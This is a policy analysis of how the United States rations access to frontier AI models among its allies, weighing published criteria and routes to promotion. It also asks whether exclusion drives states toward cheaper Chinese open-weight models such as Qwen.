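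Staged release lets a developer correct mistakes while few people are exposed to them. OpenAI released GPT-2, a far weaker model than today's, in stages in 2019 to give people time to study its effects between releases. Some allies accept this reasoning. According to HeadTopics, David Wroe of Good Ancestors wants Australia to get access first, but he understands why American companies and officials are careful about access to such powerful tools.

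These arguments justify a delay, but not necessarily secret rules about who must wait. Hurel contrasts the American framework with the EU's AI Act, which sets out publicly when the AI Office may demand documents from a developer or evaluate its model. The United States could keep its exact cyber threshold classified, since publishing it might reveal which attacks officials fear most. Publishing the security checks that a trusted partner must pass would carry much less risk.

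### Three grievances and possible remedies

Some allies object to ranking below others. Around 2009, France asked for the same status as the Five Eyes members, and in 2026 the EU waited months for a model that Britain already had. Published criteria might not ease this resentment, because they would make the ranking easier to see. The January 2025 diffusion rule's list was public, but the Trump administration still cited damage to relations with second-tier countries when it abandoned the rule.

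Giving lower-ranked allies a way to earn promotion would do more to reduce resentment. The diffusion rule, for example, offered governments a larger chip allowance if they aligned with American security rules. Germany had no such option with the Five Eyes in 2013, because the members' trust rested on decades of familiarity that Germany could not gain by meeting a condition. AI access is better suited to gradual promotion, since a supplier can extend it one model at a time. But promotion would not satisfy a state that wants to rank first, and it would disappoint allies working towards it if the requirements changed with each new model.

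Other complaints, including Sharaf's, are about not knowing the rules or having no influence over them, and this problem is the easiest to fix. Hurel suggests that governments and companies agree now on what triggers a review and what a trusted partner must do, publish those criteria, and leave formal standards until later. A government that failed to qualify would then know what to improve, and could object if a less secure state got in ahead of it. The criteria would have to be specific, since those of Obama's review group were public but did not help Germany.

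The hardest grievance to remedy is that allies bear risks from models they cannot test. On 1 December 2026, EU digital ministers called for more international cooperation after Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the mathematical problems underlying two new encryption standards. A weakness in those standards would expose European banks and governments whether or not they had access to the models. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that the French minister, Anne Le Hénanff, rejected the idea that AI safety concerns only the places that build the models. Hungary had already proposed requiring leading laboratories to admit independent evaluators.

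A state that remains outside the group would still need prompt warnings of dangerous abilities, the results of other countries' tests, and fixes for the software it uses, because neither published criteria nor promotion would protect it. Anthropic's restricted programme already provides some of this indirectly. When a participating company fixes a widely used product, its customers abroad can install the fix, though the benefit depends on how quickly they install it.

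Even an ally with good access may want more influence over the risks. When the White House reversed its block on British testing in October, Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Britain was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation.

### Whether exclusion leads to Chinese models

Some evidence supports Hurel's warning about Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen. Huawei markets models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. A free model that runs on local machines is attractive if American models are expensive and access to them could end suddenly.

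The timing weakens the claim that American restrictions caused this. Hurel was already describing these developments in June, while the suspension was in force, so they cannot be a response to the months of uncertainty that followed. Singapore also had a technical reason to choose an open-weight model, because its developers can retrain one for the region's languages more freely than they could a closed American model, however reliable the supply.

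Price is another reason. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* presents the choice as the most advanced American technology or more affordable, open Chinese systems. Its main example is Kazakhstan, which moved to join Pax Silica in June and three weeks later became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. Kazakhstan wants investment from both sides. "Everyone is hedging", said Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat. Kazakhstan's hedging is weak evidence about the effects of exclusion, because the country is not a close American ally that lost a promised place.

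The allies that complained most mostly turned to other suppliers. ENISA tested Mistral's models, the European Commission's investment fund backed the company, and Canada put money into Cohere. NATO's communications agency got cyber models from OpenAI. These choices suggest that political distrust leads close allies to look for a second American supplier or a European or Canadian one. Low cost and freedom to adapt the models appear to explain more of the known adoption of Chinese models than distrust does.

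Better usage figures could change that judgement. If exclusion matters, banks and government bodies in countries that lost access should have increased their use of Chinese models after 12 June, and by more than those in the United States, where Chinese models were just as cheap. Download totals are not enough to test this, because they include students, companies and automated systems, and a download does not show that anyone depends on the model.

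Chinese models are also a poor replacement for the tools allies want most. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that their lag behind the frontier, then three to six months, could grow to as much as nine. Tighter controls on rented chips and stronger defences against distillation were making it harder for Chinese developers to keep up. On one broad index of model performance, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, although a recent change to the index's method had slightly hurt the Chinese models.

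Tom's Hardware found Chinese models especially disappointing in cyber security. Hurel judged in June that open-weight models were catching up in that field, so the gap may have widened again. A bank that lost access to Mythos would not get the same protection from Qwen, but a ministry translating or summarising documents might find Qwen good enough and much cheaper.

The United States could still give states a stronger political reason to turn to China. The State Department has said that a country cannot be a trusted Pax Silica partner while substantively engaging in initiatives that promote a competing vision of AI. If Washington expelled states such as Kazakhstan on those grounds, they would have less to lose by relying on Chinese models.
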